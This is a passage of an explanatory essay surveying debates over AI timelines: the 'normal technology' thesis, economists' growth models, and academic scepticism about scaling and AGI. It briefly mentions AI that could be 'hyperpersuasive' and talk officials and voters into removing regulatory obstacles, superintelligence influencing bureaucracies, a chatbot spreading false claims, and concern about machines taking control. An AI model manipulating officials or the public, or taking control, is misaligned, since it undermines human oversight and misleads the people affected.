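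The prediction about persuasion matters because a sufficiently persuasive AI could talk officials and voters into removing many of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, though it still couldn't get the result of a five-year trial in a month. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026), a writer who works on clinical-trial policy, recalls an AI lab employee asking at a dinner why anyone would bother with the subject. Teslo replied that regulation and trials would hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI, and the employee answered that AGI would soon be "hyperpersuasive". Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Teslo makes the parochialism charge outright, but only against a "particular core scene" in San Francisco, not the city's whole technology industry.

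### Why they deny that AGI is a milestone

One common definition of AGI is a system that can do all economically valuable tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor think the set of valuable tasks will keep changing. Once a machine can do a task, the task becomes cheap, and people turn to work that machines can't yet do, including work that doesn't exist today. That work then becomes the valuable part. They therefore doubt that AI will take over much of the economy at any one moment.

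Their favourite example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better within five years. The Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). Narayanan says one reason for such growth is that demand for a task rises when it becomes faster and cheaper.

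That pattern depends on people still having work to do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* raises the question of what work would remain if AI could replace human thought and robots could do all physical labour. The example of radiology can't show this, because the AI used there does only part of the job.

In the Seoul keynote, Narayanan separated four things that people often treat as one: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of them implies the others. A company might automate its AI research and still be unable to cure cancer quickly, because clinical trials often require thousands of participants and take 10 to 15 years.

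Narayanan agrees, in one sense, with people who say AGI is already here. He thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without getting any better, as organisations solve problems of reliability, regulation and access to unwritten knowledge. The first country to reach a new level of capability would therefore not automatically get the economic rewards.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded

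Their position on recursive self-improvement has changed most. In April 2025 they gave it only a few sentences, saying that it might be possible but that a gradual increase in automation was more likely than a single breakthrough. That September they wrote in the guide that the AI community was "nowhere close" to it. They also said that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because an AI that improved its own design would still face obstacles outside itself. In a footnote they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement.

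By July 2026 the footnote had become part of the main argument. Narayanan told his audience in Seoul that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He also called it achievable in the lab, a marked change from "nowhere close" ten months earlier.

The new condition fits awkwardly with the old argument, because if the limits on AI's effects lie outside the laboratory, it isn't obvious why an event inside it should overturn the framework. Part of the answer may be that the term covers very different achievements. At one extreme, Narayanan said, a system tries many small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work, which computer scientists have done for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the entire research community. He plainly takes the second more seriously, but did not say how much automation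 would count as a discontinuity.

The AI Futures Project had already called this its key disagreement with the essay. Alexander and colleagues agree that change will be gradual, in the sense that even exponential growth has no sudden jumps, but they compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but dangerously steep. They add that slow diffusion matters least inside AI companies, which know how to use AI, face little regulation and already use their latest models. They argue that once those companies had superintelligence, it could help overcome obstacles to diffusion elsewhere, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

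The forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect fully automated AI research in 2027, which is the case Narayanan makes an exception for. Their remaining disagreement with him is about whether it will happen that soon and how many of the outside obstacles it would remove.

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research organisation, with Rishi Bommasani. The first question on its research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say that they want early warnings, although their first experiments suggest that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research.

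They explain their outlook with a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. The top left contains people who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, including many AI chief executives and, surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics. The bottom right contains people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. STABL belongs in the top right, with those who take both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously.

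The chart accompanies a change in how the founders treat bottlenecks. The 2025 essay already recommended some reforms to help AI spread, but it used bottlenecks mainly to explain why change would be slow. Now the founders call identifying a bottleneck only the "starting point" of analysis. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, the founders want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators should change. If such changes succeeded, AI's benefits would arrive sooner than the founders' own model predicts.

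Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their central claim, that the pace of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than the pace of progress in capabilities will. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes much of this, calling them "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and doesn't show that the technology is like earlier ones. That is a fair criticism of the word "normal", but it doesn't refute the prediction of slow change.

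### Objections to the word "normal"

Ethan Zuckerman, who wrote the Prospect column, sympathizes with the argument but worries that "normal" implies a technology that behaves in ways people understand. For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered unrelated questions with false claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that they never meant "predictable" by "normal", and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

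In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), the education writer Audrey Watters objects to the phrase "normal technology" from the opposite side to the AI Futures Project. Watters grants that Narayanan and Kapoor chose the phrase to resist hype about superintelligence, but doesn't accept that AI now works as advertised. Watters argues that calling AI normal places it in a familiar story in which technology always leads to progress. Citing the historian David Noble, Watters says that corporate and military interests shaped earlier automation while its engineers presented themselves as neutral. People who hear that AI is the next step in that story may conclude that they have to accept it.

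Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and Narayanan warned his colleagues in Seoul against letting AI take over their work "instead of setting clear boundaries". But they want governments to promote the spread of AI through training, open data and better energy infrastructure. A teacher who thinks chatbots don't belong in a classroom at all would find much more advice from them on adapting to AI than on refusing it.

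## Economists on slow adoption and limited growth

Economists have tried to quantify the slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but they disagree. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). By 2035, the gap between the extremes would amount to nearly a quadrillion dollars. Economists near the low end argue that AI can profitably do only a small share of today's work, that firms need years to reorganise around a new technology, and that the work AI can't do will hold back the rest. Several of them are enthusiastic about the technology itself.

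### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, published the best-known low estimate that same year. He estimated the effect of AI on total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of technology's contribution to growth. If a task makes up 1 percent of the economy and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy gains about 0.1 percent. To add up the gains across all tasks, Acemoglu multiplied four numbers, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists:

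gain = (share of the economy in tasks AI could do) × (share of those worth automating) × (saving on labour costs) × (labour's share of the total cost)

= 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

That is 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Multiplying the last two numbers gives 14.4 percent, the average saving on the whole cost of a task.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu in 2024 and got 6.8 percent. Replacing his inputs with theirs, one at a time, shows which inputs account for the difference.

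| Input changed (each row keeps the changes above it) | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None (Acemoglu's inputs) | 0.66% |
| AI could do 60 percent of tasks, up from 20 | 2.0% |
| 50 percent of those are worth automating, up from 23 | 4.3% |
| AI saves 40 percent of labour costs, up from 27 | 6.4% |
| Labour is 57 percent of the cost, up from 53.5 | 6.8% |

The biggest change comes from the first input, a judgement about what AI can do that depends heavily on definitions. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which also uses Acemoglu's framework, counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. A different threshold would give a different number. People with short timelines expect the share of tasks AI can do to rise quickly, so they can accept the formula but still disagree with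 the result.

Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate since. In June 2026 he put the productivity gain over the next decade at about 0.55 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He expected firms to profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks, adding 1 to 1.5 percent to GDP. Two months earlier he had rejected predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI that widespread automation would come within a few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*).

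He thinks most research on AI and productivity exaggerates the gains because it focuses on easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy. In a July 2026 essay, translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he recalls that the speech-recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95 percent accurate in 1997. Consumers got very little from the technology over the next twenty years because of corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems.

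Acemoglu also told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. His estimate is therefore a forecast for a decade without AGI, so it can't be evidence that AGI won't arrive and is of little use for predicting what would happen if it did. In an October 2026 debate with the economist Joshua Gans, he suggested that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence", brittle systems that malfunction more often as people demand more of them. Gans replied that an AI could be both distorted and superintelligent. Gans (2026) collects both sides in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*.

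*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the calculation leaves out the ways AI could matter most, such as new science. The formula adds up savings on work people already do, so it wouldn't include the value of a drug for a disease nobody can treat today.

### Electric motors and the J-curve

Even a very useful technology may take decades to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David made this argument about computers in 1990, citing the history of the electric motor. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They reached half about two decades later.

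A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Because long shafts wasted power, owners built upwards and crowded the machines together. At first, many replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in a single-storey building with better light, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But that required a new building, and an owner whose steam plant still worked had little reason to scrap it. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

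Insiders reply that AI could do much of the work needed to adopt it. Such help would have made it easier for a factory owner to design the new building, but the owner would still have had to write off the old one. However, a firm that wants to try an AI agent already owns the computers, so the comparison with factories probably overstates the delay.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why official statistics might miss the early stages of such a change. Suppose a firm has 100 staff who make 100 units a year. For one year it moves ten of them to cleaning up records and redesigning the work around AI. Output falls to 90, so productivity appears to fall by 10 percent, although the firm has built something valuable. Statisticians count most such reorganisation as a cost rather than an investment. The next year, all 100 staff return to production and make 120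 units. Productivity now appears to rise by a third, which overstates the improvement because part of it is a return on the previous year's uncounted investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the United States had reached the rising part of the J‑curve, citing his own estimate of 2.7 percent productivity growth in 2025. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* pointed out that he had co-founded an AI consulting firm, so AI companies aren't the only ones with a financial interest in optimism. The economist Torsten Slok was unconvinced, writing "Maybe there is a J‑curve effect for AI" and then "Maybe not" (Fortune (2026) quotes both men). Slok's doubt is hard to answer early on, because an economist would expect weak productivity figures in the first years of a great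 technology as well as from a disappointing one.

### Weak links

If a job takes ten hours and AI learns to do five hours of the work instantly, the worker finishes in five hours and can do two jobs in the time one used to take. Output can't more than double, however much AI improves at that half of the work. In general, if AI reduces a share p of the time to zero, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p), which is 10 when p is 90 percent and 100 when p is 99 percent.

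Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the tasks that remain after automation weak links. For example, somebody still has to decide which calculations are worth doing, however quickly a computer can do them. The idea is also known as the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones points out that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

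Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express this with a standard formula for combining tasks:

Y = (ΣYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of each task, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential. With two tasks and σ equal to one half, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If there is one unit of each task, output is one half. If the first task becomes unlimited, output doubles to one, as in the ten-hour job. By the same arithmetic, if software were 2 percent of the economy, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent.

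Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, think automation is important. In their reconstruction of American history, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so automation helps mainly by shifting work to machines that improve quickly. They estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. They used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

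When they project the model forward, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If instead the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth eventually explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 would say that even the fast case is too slow, because its rate of automation comes from an industry that never had AGI.

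*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that checking AI's work will be the last bottleneck, and that essential human oversight could prevent runaway growth even if it made up only 1 percent of the work and AI did everything else. But an economy held back only by that last 1 percent could still produce a hundred times as much as before (1/(1 − 0.99) = 100), so a bottleneck can prevent infinite growth and still allow enormous growth.

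Weak links may also bring the dangers of AI sooner than its benefits. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a large gain requires machines to take over nearly all the weak links, but someone who wants to do harm may only have to break one, for example by hacking the financial system.

### Cowen's case for a slow take-off

Tyler Cowen of George Mason University in Virginia says he is as optimistic about AI models as the people who build them. But in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth.

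Cowen's first reason is what economists call cost disease. When some industries become much more productive, their products get cheaper, and people spend a growing share of their money on whatever has not improved. A large part of American GDP already comes from inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidises. Cowen expects these sectors to adopt AI slowly, and so to make up more of the economy as AI improves. He told "an AI guy" that sitting through a meeting of a university's Faculty Senate would be the best way to persuade the man.

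Cowen also argues that better AI makes human bottlenecks matter more. Like Teslo, he expects drug approval to hold medicine back more as AI produces ideas faster. He illustrates a version of the O-ring theory with basketball, where opponents can keep attacking the worst defender. He thinks the people in a team with AI systems will soon be its worst performers, and that most of them won't be able to tell a very good model from an even better one. Much of the extra intelligence would then go to waste. He also notes that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more.

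The basketball argument works well for teams of people and AI systems, but it is much weaker if AI systems work without people, as believers in short timelines expect. Cowen allows an exception for specialised calculations that need no human partner, and the disagreement is largely about how much of the economy that exception could eventually cover.

Cowen admits he doesn't know why American growth has rarely strayed far from 2 percent a year, through wars and several technological revolutions. He thinks anyone who can't explain this should be wary of forecasts far from 2 percent. He also doubts that standard growth models can give reliable answers about AI, which he compares to "some Star Trek technology" landing in the backyard. The steady growth rate is a reason for caution, but it held during centuries in which people did all the inventing.

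An extra half a percentage point of annual growth would also make a modest difference. An economy that grew at 2.5 percent instead of 2 would be only about 16 percent larger after thirty years, although Cowen writes that compounding would make the world very different in a few decades. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a talk in which he still gave the half-point estimate, though AI had improved enormously in the meantime. This is consistent with his argument, which never depended on models being weak, but it means an AI company could demonstrate little in a laboratory that would change his mind.

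### Economists who model explosive growth

Other economists think growth could become far faster than ever before. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain how this might happen if AI could replace human labour broadly. Today a country can build more factories but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI could do the work, the economy could spend part of its output on more chips, which would run more AI workers, who would produce more output and so more chips. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that growth about ten times as fast as today's is plausible because none of them decisively rules it out.

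Very fast growth may not require full automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that annual growth in its GATE model may exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks, a result that surprised the modellers. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to automate 50 to 70 percent of tasks. *GATE* (2025) acknowledges that the model leaves out some bottlenecks, such as laws that could stop AI from replacing lawyers and judges.

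This is consistent with the ten-hour job, where automating half the work only doubled output, because the growth rate depends on how long the doubling takes. A doubling adds about 1.4 percent a year if it takes fifty years and about 15 percent a year if it takes five. The two groups of economists therefore differ mainly in how quickly they assume automation will reach the tasks that hold back the rest. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that Tom Davidson, Anton Korinek and two colleagues have built a model in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

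Korinek, a leading economist of explosive growth, now works at Anthropic, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In September 2026, he published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* with Jones and three others. The paper models the American economy up to 2030 under three scenarios but gives no probabilities for them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
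|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with a world without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment | little changed | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

The inputs are similar to Acemoglu's, and the modest scenario produces an estimate only slightly above his. In the extreme scenario, productivity rises by about 13 percent and GDP by 32 percent. GDP rises more because automation moves work from people, whose number is roughly fixed, to machines, which firms can build more of.

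The model has weak links, with σ at one half, yet the extreme scenario, in which AI does 30 percent of the economy's work by 2030, ends with GDP growing at 15 percent a year. So weak links alone don't keep growth slow if automation spreads fast enough. The result also doesn't depend on a research explosion. By 2030 the extra research adds only 0.6 percent to the economy's stock of ideas, although Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the ways research and automation feed each other.

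In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) accept that such growth is possible in theory but say that several conditions must all hold. Automation would have to be fast across the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on what AI produces, rather than shifting their money to land or to services they want from a human being. Firms would need buyers and the confidence to invest, and cyberattacks using AI must not destroy too much of value. Finally, automated research would have to make technology advance explosively. Korinek's extreme scenario suggests, however, that a short burst of double-digit growth could happen without this last condition.

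They describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. But for the next 10 to 15 years, they consider annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline than 10 percent or more. They already regard a doubling of the economy in 15 years as massive, and that would take growth of 4.7 percent a year.

Moll has staked $40,000 on this view. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the bet is on whether inflation-adjusted American GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent from its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 between them against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side profits on average if the chance of such a year is above 20 percent, so its members could take the bet while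 thinking explosive growth unlikely.

### Who blames Silicon Valley

Cowen, Jones and Tonetti doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly, but they argue from bottlenecks and history and don't accuse anyone of parochialism. Moll and Imas cautiously make that accusation, but only after their economic argument. Their main explanation for unrealistic growth forecasts is that people "may extrapolate from their immediate environment to the rest of the economy". They also mention motivated reasoning and the elegant mathematics of growth theory as possible explanations.

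Economists who doubt that AI will bring rapid growth have real forecasts in mind. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s. But the two men may not be typical insiders, since the median AI company employee in the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected growth of 2.5 percent, the same as the median economist.

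Acemoglu blames the industry more directly. In his July essay he attributes its obsession with automation partly to an ideological fixation on AGI and superhuman machines and to technology leaders' low opinion of human skill. He also blames the big companies' habit of selling software and advertising, and a concentrated market that keeps newcomers out. He objects mostly to what the industry is trying to build, and would prefer AI that complements workers, for example by predicting which material a teacher's students will find difficult.

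Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Narayanan make a similar charge in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026). They ask how far AI is a project of automating human labour, and write that Silicon Valley's dominant answer is "almost entirely". They say people who hold this view treat automation as the technology's natural direction. Unger and Narayanan blame this on economic incentives and the culture of computer science, in both universities and companies. They don't reject all automation, but they want more research on AI that shows its sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that people can work with it.

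Their explanation for AI companies' heavy focus on programming also bears on how fast automation could spread. Programmers have published an enormous number of projects that record every step of the work, and these records are ideal training material. Law, medicine and many sciences have nothing comparable. Companies are now rushing to collect such records for other occupations, usually to automate those occupations. If they succeed, one reason to expect slow progress outside software will weaken.

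## Academic computer scientists on scaling and the idea of AGI

Many academic computer scientists think language models will not reach general intelligence just by getting larger, and that some new kind of method is needed. Even if companies collect detailed records of medicine, law and other work, these academics expect that training larger models on them would produce good imitations of those jobs but not AGI. Other academics object to the concept of AGI itself, because they think the term is too vague for anyone to forecast a date.

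### The AAAI survey

The most quoted evidence of academic doubt comes from a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). Twenty-four experienced researchers wrote the report, which was published with a survey that 475 people answered. According to Tech Policy Press, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches", which means training larger models with more data and computing power, was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

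Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent those on robots and other embodied AI. So the 76 percent is probably a share of those who chose the AGI questions, although TechSpot and others reported it as a share of all 475.

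The question was also about a method rather than a date, so someone who expected a new method in 2027 and AGI in 2029 should have answered "unlikely". Many respondents did think something other than scale was missing. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8 percent estimated that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning.

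The panel's list of gaps, as The Decoder summarises it, includes long-term planning, learning continuously, remembering particular events and understanding causes. The panel had taken into account the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But it did not call human-level AI impossible, and its chapter on embodied AI reported no intrinsic obstacle so far to building agents that perform as well as people in the physical world.

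Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a member of the panel, told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling were misplaced. He also co-chaired the chapter on ethics and safety, which takes seriously Alan Turing's expectation that machines would eventually take control. A researcher can therefore doubt scaling and still worry about AI.

### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has the most developed alternative to scaling. He spent 12 years at Meta, the last seven as chief AI scientist, and announced in November 2025 that he was leaving, according to Fortune (2025). His new company, AMI Labs, builds "world models", which are meant to predict events in the physical world and the effects of actions.

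A language model learns by predicting the next word, which is feasible because text is fairly predictable. Predicting every pixel in the next frame of a video isn't feasible, since nobody can know how each leaf on a tree will move. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* describes LeCun's argument that today's video generators hide this problem by inventing plausible details. His alternative, JEPA, converts the video into an abstract summary and then predicts the next summary. For a car approaching a junction, the summary might keep the car's position and speed but leave out the leaves. A robot with such a model could compare the likely results of braking and turning before doing either. AMI Labs' models can already flag physically impossible events in a video.

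LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. At a Paris conference in February 2025, covered in HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, he said that a four-year-old has seen more data than the largest language models. He counts 2 million fibres in the optic nerves, each carrying about one byte per second. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day would receive

2,000,000 × 3,600 × 12 × 365 × 4 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes

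by the age of four. This is slightly more than LeCun's estimate of 10¹⁴ bytes for all the public text on the internet. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because one moment of vision is mostly a repeat of the last, and children born blind learn to reason without any of this data. They do still learn by touching and moving things, which a language model can't do.

His third argument is that errors can lead a model that writes one word at a time away from a correct answer, and he warned in Paris of "exponential divergence". If each word had a one in 1,000 chance of ruining the answer, and the model could not recover, a 1,000-word answer would avoid such an error 37 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A 10,000-word answer would avoid one about once in 22,000 attempts.

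LeCun has not softened his view in 2026. In October he said in Seoul that language models do very well at programming and mathematics but that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world, according to the Chinese news site IT之家. On 29 October he and Randall Balestriero posted a study. According to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, they claim that a small model given good data can represent the world better than a language model 660 times larger. If they are right, this is evidence that language models learn inefficiently, but it doesn't show that language models will reach a limit or that the small model can do more useful work.

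### LeCun on Silicon Valley

LeCun explicitly accuses Silicon Valley of parochialism. He said in December 2025 that it was "completely hypnotised by generative models" and that work like his had to happen elsewhere, in Paris. Sifted's *Yann LeCun taps European talent for new startup* (2025) also quotes him dismissing as "bullshit" the claim that scaling current technology will produce general intelligence. Earlier that year, heise's *Meta's head of AI* reported his complaint that some Silicon Valley circles suffer from a superiority complex and think they have a monopoly on good ideas.

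By June 2026 he was also offering an explanation, saying in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* that the big laboratories poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none can risk trying something different. That would explain why the laboratories all use similar methods but not why those methods keep improving, and a method copied out of fear could still work.

LeCun also has a financial interest in the question. He made the remark about hypnosis while recruiting for a start-up that would be based partly in Paris. The company, AMI Labs, has since raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He was already making the same technical argument at Meta while it spent heavily on language models, so the start-up can't be the source of his opinion. But anyone who discounts the claims of Anthropic's founders because of their shares should discount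 his somewhat too.

Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, used similar language in Paris, calling the race to build the biggest language model a "Silicon Valley Fever Dream". Jordan works across the bay from San Francisco, so he is an outsider only by profession. He objects that the companies have no idea what they want to do with the technology, and he would rather design AI around markets and groups of people than around a single superhuman mind.

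### Marcus's list of unsolved problems

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, a 2026 post, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a draft from the previous summer in which he wrote that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". He argued then that language models still made mistakes in telling the time, comparing decimals and following the rules of chess. He blamed deeper weaknesses, including the lack of a stable model of the world and trouble with unfamiliar situations, a criticism he traces to his 1998 analysis of neural networks. He added that the last part of any AI problem is the hardest, citing Waymo, whose cars could drive around Menlo Park ten years earlier but had yet to operate in a Buffalo winter.

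Marcus thinks it "beggars belief" that researchers would solve all of these problems within 36 months. His argument depends on their needing to solve every one. If there were ten independent problems, each with an 80 percent chance of being solved in that time, the chance of solving all ten would be about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). But the problems may not be independent, and one advance could fix several. Automating most of a company's programming also doesn't require a model that never miscounts letters.

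Some of the list was soon out of date. Marcus said in the summer of 2025 that he was hard-pressed to find any domain where language models acted without human intervention, and by November 2026 METR was measuring agents on software tasks that take people a full day or more. Marcus (2026), *The great Generative AI unraveling*, also from that November, focuses on money. He argues that companies using similar methods and data can't keep a lead over each other, which forces prices down while training costs go up. He accepts that there is a case that reliability is improving, but says it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. That could bankrupt a company, but the bankruptcy would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, unless investors stopped paying for the research.

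Gary Marcus considers even 10 to 20 years a short time to prepare for AGI. He told PBS News in *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that AI companies can't be left to regulate themselves. He complains that people who predict imminent AGI gave the companies free publicity and convinced the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He blames this more on hype than on the culture of one city.

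### Systems that are more than language models

Insiders can agree that a language model alone would never become AGI, because they no longer build systems that way. They train a model on text, improve it with reinforcement learning, and give it tools such as a calculator or a programming environment. Many systems also search through several possible answers before choosing one.

These additions weaken LeCun's argument about errors. An agent fixing a bug can change the program, run the tests, read the error message and try again, so one bad line doesn't ruin everything that follows. An agent with a 30 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would solve the problem within ten attempts 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97), provided a reliable test could recognise success. Without such a test, somebody would have to check the ten answers.

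The additions also make the AAAI result harder to interpret, because calculators, compilers and proof checkers are all symbolic systems. If a language model that relied on them reached AGI in 2028, both the 61.8 percent who wanted a large symbolic component and the people in San Francisco who had predicted the date could say they had been right.

LeCun anticipated part of this reply. In February 2025 he said that researchers should abandon generative models and also reinforcement learning, which he called inefficient. But inefficiency makes training more expensive, and the companies have so far been willing to pay. His objection is much stronger for robots, which can't try to cross a road a million times to learn how.

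The physical world may matter less to short timelines than LeCun suggests, because insiders expect to reach AGI by automating AI research, which is largely programming and mathematics. He says language models excel in those fields. If they could automate most of that research, they might help invent the world models he thinks are missing. He could still be right that they can't, if new ideas in AI depend on something language models lack. This disagreement is narrower than his frequent comparison between a cat and a chatbot suggests.

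### Whether AGI is too vague to have a date

The conceptual objection to AGI would remain even if every technical problem were solved. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that researchers should stop organising their field around AGI. Its 16 authors include employees of Google and Hugging Face as well as academics. They identify six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, and deliberately give no definition of their own.

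The first trap is an illusion of consensus, in which people use "AGI" to mean different goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think much of this disagreement is about values, so better wording would not settle it. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition and be useless at looking after children, which parents do without pay. Whether that matters depends on what a person wants AI for.

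"General" is just as unclear. It can mean that a system performs many tasks its makers chose in advance, or that it can learn any new task. An AI that did a thousand kinds of office work but couldn't learn a new job would be general only in the first sense. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun calls AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is itself quite specialised.

According to the paper, vague goals also produce bad science because nobody can refute a claim about them. A forecaster who predicted AGI by 2027 could choose a definition at the end of that year and then either declare success or ask for more time. In early 2026 a commentary in Nature claimed that AGI had already arrived, because language models meet the standard people use to recognise general intelligence in each other. Eryk Salvaggio, one of the paper's 16 authors, replied in *The Illusion of AGI,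 or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026). Salvaggio traces the claim to functionalism, the philosophical view that something is a mind because of how it works and behaves, whatever it is made of. The dispute is partly about what a mind is, which further benchmarks would not settle.

Another trap is the "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives determine what a field pursues. This resembles the charge that short timelines are good for business, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also apply the idea of a goal lottery to universities, where researchers chase top benchmark scores to advance their careers.

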